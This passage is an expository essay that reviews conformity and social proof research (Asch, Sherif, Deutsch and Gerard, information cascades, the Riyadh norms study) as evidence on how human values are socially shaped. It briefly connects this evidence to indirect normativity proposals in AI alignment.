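# Conformity and Social Proof Research as Evidence about How Human Values Are Socially Shaped

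## What it means for a value to be socially shaped

Conformity is a change in a person's answer, opinion or behaviour towards that of other people, caused by knowing or guessing what they think or do. Social psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1930s, first with simple perceptual judgements, such as the length of a line, and later with littering, drinking, moral dilemmas and political opinions. The research bears on where human values come from, but most of it measures something narrower than a change in values. A student who names the wrong line because everyone before him named it has changed his answer, but may not have changed anything else. Using such a result as evidence about values requires knowing what changed and whether the change lasted once the others had left.

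A married man of thirty in Riyadh, a composite based mostly on survey data, agrees on an anonymous form that women should be free to work outside the home. With his friends he avoids the subject, and when it comes up he nods along with the disapproval he expects from them. His wife would like a job, but he has never helped her look for one. His private value is what he holds to be good when nobody else will learn his answer. His stated value is what he says he values, whether to friends or to an interviewer. His enacted value is what his choices suggest he values. An outsider who judged him only by his dinner conversation or his household would get his private value wrong.

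*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports that 87% of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh agreed anonymously that women should be free to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. In a national survey of young married men, only 4% had a wife working outside the home, but this is weak evidence of what the husbands value, since a wife may not want a job or may not find one. What such men say aloud is less well documented, partly because many of them reported hardly ever discussing the matter with male friends and relatives.

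Private values are also hard to measure, because a nervous respondent may shade even an anonymous answer. To check for this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some respondents a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported, so that nobody revealed a view on any single item. Comparing the average count with and without the item on women's work put support at 80%, against 82% for the direct question. This suggests that respondents answered honestly, but it is less reassuring about what the question captured. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. A man might favour women's freedom to work and still think the family suffers, so the private value a survey records depends on what the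 researcher asks.

### Two kinds of influence, two kinds of norm

In a 2004 review of the field, Cialdini and Goldstein define conformity as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. Two neighbours who both carry umbrellas in the rain are not conforming if neither changed their behaviour to match the other. Evidence that friends resemble each other is therefore not enough to show conformity.

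Values are commonly shaped through social proof, which is treating what others do as a sign of what is correct or sensible. In an article by the W. P. Carey School of Business (2007), the psychologist Robert Cialdini gave the example of a hotel sign telling guests that most people who had stayed in the room reused their linens, which worked much better than the usual appeals to the environment.

The standard explanation of why people follow others dates from 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined informational influence as accepting what one gets from another person "as evidence about reality". They defined normative influence as influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which in practice mostly means following others to win approval or avoid disapproval.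 Informational influence can occur without normative influence. In their example, someone who misjudges a line may well change his mind after seeing a different reading from a reliable measuring instrument, which cannot approve or disapprove of him.

Deutsch and Gerard also tried to separate the two motives for conforming, wanting to fit in with others and treating their answers as information. Students judged lines after three other people had given unanimous wrong answers. They made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction when face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. When the experimenters kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the others. The prize for accuracy made students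 less accurate, apparently because it turned strangers into a team. The effect could also be partly informational, if students expected teammates to judge more carefully with tickets at stake. Deutsch and Gerard thought not, since the others appeared to be trying to be right in both conditions. The errors that remained behind the partitions without a prize are harder to interpret. Deutsch and Gerard attributed them to informational influence, but admitted that many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Cialdini and Goldstein later concluded that the two motives are conceptually distinct but often difficult to disentangle.

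Values raise a further difficulty. Other people can be right about the length of a line because its length is a fact. Whether a neighbour's approval of working wives is evidence of anything depends on whether ethical questions have right answers, which the psychologists' definition leaves open.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve of. The two can differ, as when a whole campus drinks heavily but few students think it wise. A perceived norm is what a person believes the others do or approve of, rightly or wrongly. A norm can guide people's actions only if they perceive it. The man in Riyadh responds to an injunctive norm that he wrongly believes most of his neighbours support, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

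"Norm" has different senses in "normative influence" and "descriptive norm." Normative influence is about approval. A descriptive norm, on Cialdini and colleagues' account, motivates people mainly by informing them: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." A message about a descriptive norm can therefore work without any normative influence. The injunctive norm is closer to what Deutsch and Gerard meant by that term. Philosophers also use "normative" to mean concerning what one ought to do.

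### Going along with a view and coming to hold it

A person who conforms to a group may or may not believe what he now says. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) described three processes of social influence from a model he had devised fifty years earlier. In compliance, someone accepts influence to get a reward or approval, or to escape punishment or disapproval, and tends to show the new behaviour only where the other party can observe it. In internalisation, he accepts influence because it fits his own values, and the new behaviour appears whenever those values are relevant. Kelman added identification for cases such as the religious convert, whose belief is sincere but depends on his relationship to a person or group and weakens when he is not thinking about that relationship.

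Kelman uses "internalisation" more narrowly than usual. The word usually covers any case in which someone comes to hold privately a view he first encountered as the group's. In Kelman's sense, a person internalises a new opinion when he adopts it because it fits his existing values, so internalisation can change his opinion without changing his values.

The two schemes plausibly tend to line up, as textbooks present them, but they don't do so by definition. According to BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, while people yield to normative influence in order to belong. But someone can give in to please his friends and find a year later that he agrees with them. Someone else can believe a crowd about where the baggage carousel is and never think about it again.

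### Four claims of rising strength

"Values are socially shaped" can mean at least four things:

1. People's answers shift when they are in company.
2. Their behaviour shifts when they learn what others do.
3. Their private values shift.
4. Other people's conduct formed their values in the first place.

Each claim about values is stronger than the one above it, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for those below it. The last claim could be true even if the one before it were false. Children might absorb their values from the people around them and then, as adults, keep those values under pressure from any group.

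Shifts in answers are the easiest to establish. The researcher compares people who answer in front of a group with people who answer alone. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran a recent version in Bern with 210 participants, each seated among five confederates (people working for the experimenter) who gave wrong answers aloud. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found conformity there too. But they recorded opinions spoken in front of five strangers, which are stated values that the participants may not have held.

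A field experiment is the natural way to study behaviour. Researchers randomly vary who learns what others do, then observe what people choose. Cialdini and colleagues covered the floor of a hospital car park with litter on some occasions and cleaned it on others, and left a handbill on every windscreen. Of the drivers who found litter, 41% dropped the handbill, against 11% in the clean car park. Drivers might have littered more on the dirty floor because one more handbill does less harm there. To test this, the researchers had a confederate drop a handbill in view of some drivers, which should draw attention to the state of the floor. In the clean car park, littering then fell from 14% to 6%. Both the harm explanation and plain imitation predict the opposite, although the drop was not statistically significant on its own. The Saudi study has a related design, but gave people information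 about what others approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the men how many in their session supported women working, and the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by 9 percentage points from 23%.

Neither experiment shows a change in private values. The researchers in the Saudi study acknowledge this. They did not ask the men for their own opinions again afterwards, and since most had been in favour from the start, enacted values most likely moved towards private ones. To show that private values shift, a study has to measure them in private before and after the social influence, preferably with a delay and a comparison group that was not exposed to it.

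Kelman tested his model in 1958. Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews on an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as someone with control over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. Opinion change held up across all three only for the credible speaker. This is good evidence that people can change their opinions publicly without changing them privately, but opinions on a court ruling after a single recording are some way short of values. Field studies tend to get closer to real values but give weaker evidence of what caused the change. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes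 earlier work in which male students' private attitudes to drinking drifted over time towards what they wrongly took to be the average student's view. Nobody had randomly assigned the students their mistaken beliefs, so something else about campus life could have changed their attitudes.

The claim that other people's conduct forms a person's values is the most familiar claim about social shaping and the hardest to test. Solomon Asch, the psychologist who ran the best-known conformity experiments, opened *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) by calling it a truism that social influences shape everyone's practices, judgements and beliefs. His examples were a child who learns the local dialect to its finest nuances and a member of a cannibal tribe who considers cannibalism proper. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to upbringings, so the usable evidence is indirect,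 such as comparisons of adopted children, of migrants' descendants who grew up under the same laws, or of regions with different histories. Bursztyn and colleagues cite economics research on cultural traits that persist over the long term. Such studies can show that values cluster and persist within communities. They can less easily show that other people's conduct is the cause, because parents and neighbours also pass on wealth and schooling, and parents pass on genes.

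These distinctions matter to anyone trying to find out what is good by consulting people. Some proposals in AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems suitable aims, rely on indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing them down. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. LessWrong illustrates it with a person who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but would drop the idea if he saw how much bitterness towards their wearers lay behind it. If company changes only what people say and do, this kind of idealisation can reveal their private values, as when the man in Riyadh learns what his neighbours think. If groups change private values as well, the procedure needs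 a way to distinguish learning from distortion. And if others' conduct formed the values from the beginning, there may be no earlier, unsocialised set to recover. That need not be a defect, since other people are often right. But a proposal that consults what people say, do or would endorse then needs a standard for telling good social influence from bad, and it can't simply take that standard from the same people.

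### Conformity rates and effect sizes

Researchers report the strength of conformity in two main ways. The conformity rate is the share of trials on which people give the group's wrong or opposed answer. The other measure is the share of people who give way at least once. Suppose ten people each face six trials with a wrong majority, and 20 of the 60 answers follow it. The conformity rate is 33%, which is also Franzen and Mader's figure for judging lines. This does not mean that a third of people are conformists, because all ten might have given way twice, or four of them five times each and the other six never. The share who gave way at least once would be 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. The two measures are easy to confuse. For one replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Franzen and Mader give an error rate of 35%, while Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review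 of Research on Conformity*, give a "conformity rate" of 59.2%, which is a share of people. Either figure also needs a baseline, because people make some mistakes when alone.

The other measure is Cohen's d, an effect size that allows comparison between studies with different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of individuals from their own group's average:

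$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Suppose people who have seen a majority's opinion rate a policy 6 out of 10 on average, people who haven't rate it 5, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2. The effect size d is then (6 − 5)/2, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group will give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 64% of the time. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at a d of 0.1. The size of d also depends on what the researcher measured. If people answered aloud in a group, a large d shows a large effect on the values they state, but doesn't show how large any effect on their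 private values is.

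## Conforming when the right answer is obvious

The best-known evidence that people change their answers in a group comes from a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had 123 male American college students match the lengths of lines just after a group of fellow students had given a wrong answer. Textbooks usually present the result as proof of how readily people conform. Asch thought it showed at least as much about how people resist the group. Supporters of either interpretation can cite accurate figures from his data.

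### The procedure

A member of the group recruited each subject by telling him that an experiment on vision was about to start and needed one more person. The subject found the others, usually seven or more, waiting for the experimenter. They sat in two rows of a classroom and left him the second-to-last seat in the second row, so that he would hear all but one of them answer before his turn.

The experimenter then stood two cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One showed a standard line and the other showed three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which was the same length as the standard. Each person called out a number in turn, and the experimenter wrote it down without comment. The session had 18 trials. On six, including the first two, the group answered correctly, which Asch hoped would make it seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, every member named the same wrong line,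 which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The members had instructions to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the subject, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers.

For comparison, 37 students from a similar college judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. They made three errors in 444 critical judgements.

### What the students did

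| Wrong answers out of 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students facing the group (123) | 29 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Students judging alone (37) | 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The students facing the group answered wrongly on 36.8% of critical trials, compared with less than 1% for those judging alone. The median student made three errors in twelve critical trials. The same 123 students made only three mistakes in 738 judgements when the group answered correctly, so bad eyesight or carelessness can't explain the errors.

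The average describes few of the students well. Twenty-nine never followed the group and six always did. Thirty-five students made eight or more errors each and account for 334 of the 542 errors, or 62%. Another 35 made between one and three errors each and account for only 15%.

Students also tended to continue as they had begun. The second half of the session repeated the trials from the first. Students who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 errors in the second, while those who had followed the group all six times averaged 5.7. Asch had watched each student in only one situation, so he could not tell whether this consistency reflected a lasting trait or a course the student happened to settle on in the first few minutes.

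The share of wrong answers rose from 28% when the standard line was three inches long to 48% when it was eight inches long. This suggests that doubt about the lines played some part, although Asch warned that he had varied several features at once. Doubt probably doesn't explain all the errors. In his Scientific American article, Asch described trying and failing to find a discrepancy so large that nobody would go along with the wrong answer. Some students still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

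Other students gave answers between the right one and the group's. On half of the critical trials, the group chose the wrong line that differed more from the correct length. Students made 259 errors on those trials, and in 50 of them they chose the other wrong line. In 49 of those 50, that line's length was between the correct length and the group's choice. Students chose it only once when it was on the other side of the correct length. Asch interpreted these errors as compromises between what the students saw and what they heard.

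### More opponents, or one ally

The Scientific American article also reports that the error rate depended on the size of the group. Students erred on 3.6% of critical trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Beyond three, the rate stayed between 31% and 37% for groups of up to 15.

These figures are less solid than their fame suggests. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that the published accounts give different group sizes. The largest group has 16 members in one paper, 10 to 15 in a reprint of the same paper and 15 in the magazine. Bond then combined 125 experiments that used the line task. When people answered aloud in front of the group, conformity rose slightly with group size, but groups of three to seven produced broadly similar effects. This supports the original claim reasonably well over a narrow range. Apart from Asch, nobody in Bond's collection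 had used more than nine opponents, so the line experiments provide little evidence about how someone responds when a whole town or profession disagrees with them.

A single ally made much more difference than extra opponents. According to the Scientific American article, students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered truthfully. Even a dissenter who always picked a line further off than the group's cut errors to 9%. When students lost an ally, the effect depended on how he left. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 students made no errors, and then joined the majority. Errors immediately rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. They rose less when the ally instead left the room for a supposed appointment with the dean.

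The wildly wrong dissenter reduced conformity even though he gave students no evidence for the correct line. He may have made dissent less embarrassing, which would be normative influence, or he may have made the majority look less reliable by showing that people in the room could misjudge lines, which would be informational influence. The result fits both explanations equally well. Either way, much of the pressure to conform depended on unanimity, and outside the laboratory people seldom face a group that is unanimous about anything contested.

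### Forty years of repetitions

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 133 experiments with the line task, covering 4,627 people in 17 countries. On average, people went along with the group's wrong answer on 29% of critical trials, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used exactly the same lines as the 1956 study and seated confederates in the room averaged 25%, below the original 37%.

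The average effect size was a d of 0.92, which is large by the usual convention. People judging alone hardly vary, so Bond and Smith divided the difference in errors by the standard deviation of the people under pressure. The same method, applied to the averages of 4.41 errors under pressure and 0.08 alone in the table above, gives:

$$d = \frac{4.41 - 0.08}{3.84} \approx 1.1$$

The bell-curve interpretation of d doesn't work here because the number of errors per person clusters at zero, with the rest spread thinly up to twelve. On this task, a d near 1 can result from some people conforming on nearly every trial while others don't conform at all.

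Among the 97 American experiments, conformity probably declined after the early 1950s, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The effect size, d, fell by about 0.08 per decade after adjusting for other differences between the experiments. Without those adjustments, the trend was half as steep and not statistically significant. Conformity was higher among women, and lower when the majority were people the subject would regard as outsiders.

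Bond and Smith compared countries using three international surveys of values. By all three, conformity was higher in more collectivist countries, meaning those where people put more weight on their group's goals relative to their own. These measures predicted conformity better than the size of the majority did. The result suggests that a society's values affect how far people conform, but it doesn't show whether conforming changes their values. The evidence is also fairly coarse, because the surveys and the experiments involved different people, and ten of the 17 countries contributed a single experiment each.

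The best of the three cultural models, which also included group size, sex, date and several features of the procedure, explains only about a quarter of the variation between experiments. Bond and Smith suspected that some participants had seen through the deception, which is difficult to maintain. Few reports include enough information to check whether this happened.

Some attempts to replicate Asch's conformity effect failed. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce it with British students around 1980 and called the original "a child of its time". Lalancette and Standing found no conformity among Canadian students in 1990, using a variant of the task. But Bond and Smith point out that other experimenters in the 1980s and early 1990s found levels comparable to the original in Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Britain, so the era can't be the whole explanation. Perrin and Spencer also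 found much more conformity among unemployed West Indians in Britain than among white students. Samples in this field are small, and the margin of error on Asch's earlier series was about ten percentage points either way, so an exact repetition could come out well above or below it by chance. The failures are good evidence against treating a conformity rate of one third as a constant of human nature, but weak evidence that the effect disappeared.

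### Paying people to be right

Students in the 1956 experiment lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. If they went along with the group mainly because the lines didn't matter, a modest reward for accuracy should have stopped them.

Franzen and Mader tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces conformity in their Bern experiment. Each participant judged ten sets of lines, and five confederates answered wrongly on six of them. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a random half earned one more franc for each correct answer. On the six sets where the confederates were wrong, participants without the extra money gave wrong answers 33% of the time (1.97 errors per person), compared with 25% (1.47 errors) for those who could earn it.

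Payment reduced conformity by a quarter. The participants who still conformed may have thought the group was right or preferred losing a franc to contradicting five people. The reward was too small to tell which, and Franzen and Mader ask whether a larger one would eliminate the errors. Their line comparisons were also harder than the original ones because they deliberately made some of the differences small. Without payment, the error rate ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another. Both halves of the sample faced confederates, so the experiment didn't measure how often people misjudge the harder lines when they are alone. Some of the 33% may be ordinary mistakes, so its closeness to the original 36.8% is weaker evidence of replication than it seems.

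Earlier studies of incentives, which Franzen and Mader review, seem to contradict one another:

- Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness tasks alongside two confederates and offered $20 to the most accurate. When the task was easy, the prize roughly halved conformity, to 15%. When it was hard, the prize increased it.
- Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions. Payments for correct answers made them choose that answer more often.
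- Fujita and Mori found that conformity vanished when they rewarded individuals for accuracy, but only ten people were in that condition and some may have noticed the trick.

Franzen and Mader seem to go too far in concluding that their result casts doubt on the studies in which payment increased conformity. A reward could make people rely on whichever source they trust more, which would be the majority's answer for a trivia question they can't answer and their own eyes for matching two lines in plain view. Baron and colleagues found this pattern when they varied difficulty within one experiment, though with few people in each condition. It also matters who gets the prize. Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to accurate groups, and this made students err more.

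### What the errors mean

Asch complained that psychologists had taken "slavish submission to group pressure" as the model for all social influence, and he concluded that most of the estimates in his own experiments were independent of the majority. He was also troubled by the conformity he found. In Scientific American, he called it "a matter of concern" that well-meaning young people would call white black, but he warned readers not to underestimate the capacity for independence.

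Textbooks have mostly emphasized the conformity in Asch's study and underreported the dissent. Friend, Rafferty and Bramel argued in 1990 that decades of textbooks had misread the study as a demonstration of conformity. Richard Griggs, a psychologist at the University of Florida, later examined 20 recent introductory textbooks and found that the slant had grown worse. *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that 14 of the 20 gave the percentage of answers that followed the group, while one gave the larger percentage that did not. Sixteen reported that about 75% of students conformed at least once, but none reported that 95% dissented at least once. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, goes further and says Asch concluded that people tend to conform to group opinions even against their own judgement.

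Griggs has a fair complaint about the selection, but the 95% figure is no better a summary than the 75% figure. The 75% who conformed include students who followed the group only once in twelve trials, and the 95% who dissented include students who followed it eleven times. It's more useful to ask what each student did most of the time. Of the 123 students, 77 defied the group on more than half of the critical trials, 39 followed it on more than half, and seven split evenly. The most common number of conforming answers was zero, which is hard to reconcile with the view that conformity is the normal response. But anyone who thinks the experiment mainly shows independence has to explain why nearly a third of students gave an obviously wrong answer more often than the right one.

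A different defence of the students is that going along was sensible. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality, mentions Robert Aumann's theorem that honest people who reason by the rules of probability, start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. In the control group, people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. If seven honest people with equally good eyes independently contradict a student, he should therefore conclude that he is the one who is wrong. By this reasoning, the 29 students who never yielded were the unreasonable ones, unless they doubted that the others were honest or had judged independently. Such doubts would have been correct, because the others were following a script.

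Hodges and Geyer (2006) offer a more ambitious reinterpretation, which Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* quotes at length. They accept that the experiment posed a moral dilemma, but deny that truth was the only value at stake. In their view, a student also owed the others some trust, which meant taking their reports seriously, and some solidarity, which meant not treating them as fools. Over twelve trials he could honour all three values by mostly reporting what he saw and occasionally agreeing with the group, to signal that he was listening and did not think them crazy. On this view, the median score of three agreements in twelve might be good manners. Hodges and Geyer also cite Asch's anecdote about a student who never went along with the group's wrong answers. He said "sir" when he dissented ("Three, sir") but not when everyone agreed. They suggest he was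 telling his peers that duty to the experimenter left him no choice.

This account fits part of the distribution well. It gives a reason why 35 students went along one to three times, whereas the other accounts treat these students as either weak or nearly heroic. It also suits the compromise errors, in which students moved towards the group without fully joining it, although someone who was merely unsure might do the same. But those 35 students produced only 15% of the errors. Most came from students who agreed eight times or more, and someone who gives the group's answer on nearly every trial is no longer politely signalling disagreement. The timing is also a problem for this account, because students who gave way on the first critical trial made an average of 7.6 errors in the remaining eleven. Cognition and Culture makes the courteous pattern look more common than it was by stating that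 75% of participants agreed less than 25% of the time, when the figure from the distribution is 38%.

Hodges and Geyer also predicted, unlike most others, that people would agree with strangers more often than with friends, because friends can be blunt with each other. There is little evidence for this. In 1956, students at the small private college, who often knew the members of their group, made the fewest errors, an average of 4.0 against 5.2 and 4.7 at the other two colleges. But those differences were not statistically significant, and the colleges differed in many other ways. Bond and Smith found little difference between majorities of friends and of strangers across the American experiments, and they cite a Japanese study by Williams and Sogon in which friends produced much more conformity.

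These problems don't rule out the broader idea that agreement can express a value. Bond and Smith made a similar point about collectivist countries, where people may consider it tactful to agree in public while disagreeing in private, and insensitive to dissent openly. They suggested that "conformity" may be the wrong word for what the task measures there. If so, a wrong answer about a line can misreport what a person sees but still show that he values getting on with the people in the room. The answers alone don't show which students were being tactful, which were unsure of their eyes and which were afraid of looking odd. The Scientific American article reports that nearly all of the students said afterwards that independence was preferable to conformity, though three-quarters had gone along with the group at least once. Either they had fallen short of a value they held, or they did not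 think a few concessions counted against it.

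## Following others when the answer is unclear

Asch's students could check the group's answer against two cards in plain view. People have more reason to follow others when they can't check an answer, and questions about how to live are usually harder to check than the length of a line. Two decades earlier, the Turkish-born psychologist Muzafer Sherif had used a light in a dark room to study how people judge what they can't check.

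### Agreeing about a light that never moved

In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Sherif seated male students in complete darkness, five metres from a point of light. A small stationary light in the dark seems to wander, which the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* attributes partly to tiny eye movements. Sherif told the students that the light would move and asked them 100 times per session how far it had moved.

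Nineteen students made their estimates alone. Each settled into his own range, and their median estimates ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. Another 40 students worked in pairs and trios, calling out their estimates in any order they liked. In half of these groups, the members had one session alone and then three together, while in the other half they had three together and then one alone.

In the four pairs that began alone, the partners' medians were 4.4 inches apart on average. By their third session together, the gap had shrunk to about half an inch. The four pairs that began together agreed almost at once, and when they later judged alone, on a different day, their medians were still only 0.45 inches apart on average. Only the experimenter was listening by then, so a wish to please the partner can't easily explain the agreement. The agreement is therefore better evidence of private change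 than Asch's errors are. But there were only four such pairs, and people tend to keep whatever scale they start with, as four students who judged alone in three separate sessions mostly did. The partners may have formed a scale together and then kept using it out of habit.

Only about a quarter of the students in groups said afterwards that the others had influenced them. Sherif concluded that people can be influenced without being aware of it, although some may have been reluctant to admit it. Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, later asked whether people in such experiments really see things differently or only report what will seem agreeable. Estimates that persist in private suggest that people's judgements really changed, but they don't show that the light looked different.

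The experimenter also influenced what people reported. Sherif told 20 students in Ankara which way the light would move, right or left, and 84% of their reports fell in the suggested quarter of the visual field. In one of the trios, the most common estimate for all three members was at first zero, which was correct. One of them then asked whether the light was really moving, because he had held up a finger in front of it and the light had not crossed it. Before the next session the experimenter told the group not to move any part of their bodies, which ruled out their only method of checking. The most common estimate rose to four inches for all three students and stayed there, even when they judged alone.

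### How long an arbitrary norm lasts

Sherif's groups formed their own norms. In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*, Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the same illusion but had confederates introduce a norm, then tracked what happened to it as the confederates left. In the strongest version, three confederates gave estimates of 15 to 16 inches in front of one real participant. Groups without confederates averaged about four inches. After each round of judgements, or "generation", one confederate left and a new participant joined. Once all the confederates had gone, the longest-serving participant left after each round.

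The exaggerated norm persisted for several generations after the last confederate left, but it declined sharply towards the natural level. To explain the decline, Jacobs and Campbell proposed that each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to what he saw than earlier members had, and that the next newcomer learned from those estimates.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, thought the planted norm had been too implausible to last because it was far too high and allowed only one inch of variation, while natural estimates vary by about seven. They repeated the experiment with a seven-inch range, centred on either 12 or 18 inches. The table gives the median estimate in inches, counting generations from when every member was a real participant.

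| Generation | No confederates | Planted norm of 12 | Planted norm of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The 18-inch norm lost most of its influence within four generations, while the 12-inch norm was still well above the natural level after eight. Each condition had only two groups, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the more extreme norm clearly fell faster.

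Both experiments suggest that copying alone can't sustain an arbitrary norm if each newcomer's own experience conflicts with it. They are weaker evidence about norms that don't conflict with experience. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three separately chose numbers that had to add up to a target. Groups given a needlessly complicated procedure had replaced it by the fourth generation. Groups given an easy one kept it for all eleven generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy. MacNeil and Sherif also doubted that guesses about a light resemble politics or religion, where people may keep attitudes for generations after circumstances have changed.

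### Information cascades

Sherif's students had almost no information to share. Economists have studied what happens when each person has a little information and can see what others chose but not why they chose it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can then all make the same mistake, even if none cares about fitting in. In an informational cascade, a person does best to follow those who went before, whatever her own information suggests.

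Suppose villagers choose one at a time between two kinds of seed, A and B. One is better for everyone, and at the start A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each villager has a private signal, such as the result of a small trial, that points to the better seed 70% of the time. She also sees what everyone before her planted. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

The first villager follows her signal. The second can work out what that signal was. If his own agrees, he plants the same seed, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both plant the better seed is therefore:

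$$0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.595$$

The chance that both plant the worse one is:

$$0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195$$

The remaining 21% of the time they plant different seeds.

Now suppose both planted A, but the third villager's signal favours B. Two choices of A have a probability of 0.595 if A is better and 0.195 if B is. Her own signal has a probability of 0.3 if A is better and 0.7 if B is. The chance that A is better is then:

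$$\frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57$$

She should plant A against her own evidence. She would also have planted A if her signal had favoured it, so the fourth villager learns nothing from her choice. If his signal is also contrary, he is still 57% confident that A is better and plants it too, as does the thousandth villager in the same position. After a thousand identical choices, an outsider should still be only 75% confident that A is better. One independent signal would justify less confidence than that, and two agreeing signals would justify 84%.

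If the first two villagers plant different seeds, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. Each later pair has the same 21% chance of planting different seeds, so fewer than 1% of villages are still undecided after six people. Of the villages that settle, about 75% (0.595/0.79) settle on the better seed and about a quarter on the worse one. A villager who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching others adds about five percentage points. If eleven villagers had instead shared their signals and voted, they would have been right 92% of the time.

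A cascade is also fragile. In the example, one public report no more reliable than a private signal would be enough to make the next villager consult her own evidence again, however many people had already planted A. By contrast, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent to grow sturdier as more people join. Their possible example of a fragile cascade is a New Mexico village where none of the 84 growers planted a new hybrid corn in 1945 and 60% did in 1947. By 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse, although it yielded three times as much. The growers may have copied each other in planting the corn, but they could just as well have given it up after tasting it themselves, without copying anyone.

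The result depends on people seeing others' choices but not their reasons. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), explains that cascades generally disappear when people can adjust their choices by degrees, because small differences in behaviour then reveal what each person knows. Someone who talks to the neighbours about their reasons should also do better than someone who only watches them. Cascades are therefore most plausible for yes-or-no decisions that others see without learning the reasons, such as whether to marry or have children. The review also cites evidence from kidney transplants, where patients turned down good organs because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

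### What people do in the laboratory

In a typical cascade experiment, the experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with different mixes of coloured balls. Each participant privately sees one ball from that urn, hears the earlier guesses and then guesses which urn it is, earning money for a correct answer. Cascades do form, but people follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against what her own ball suggested only when the odds of its being wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

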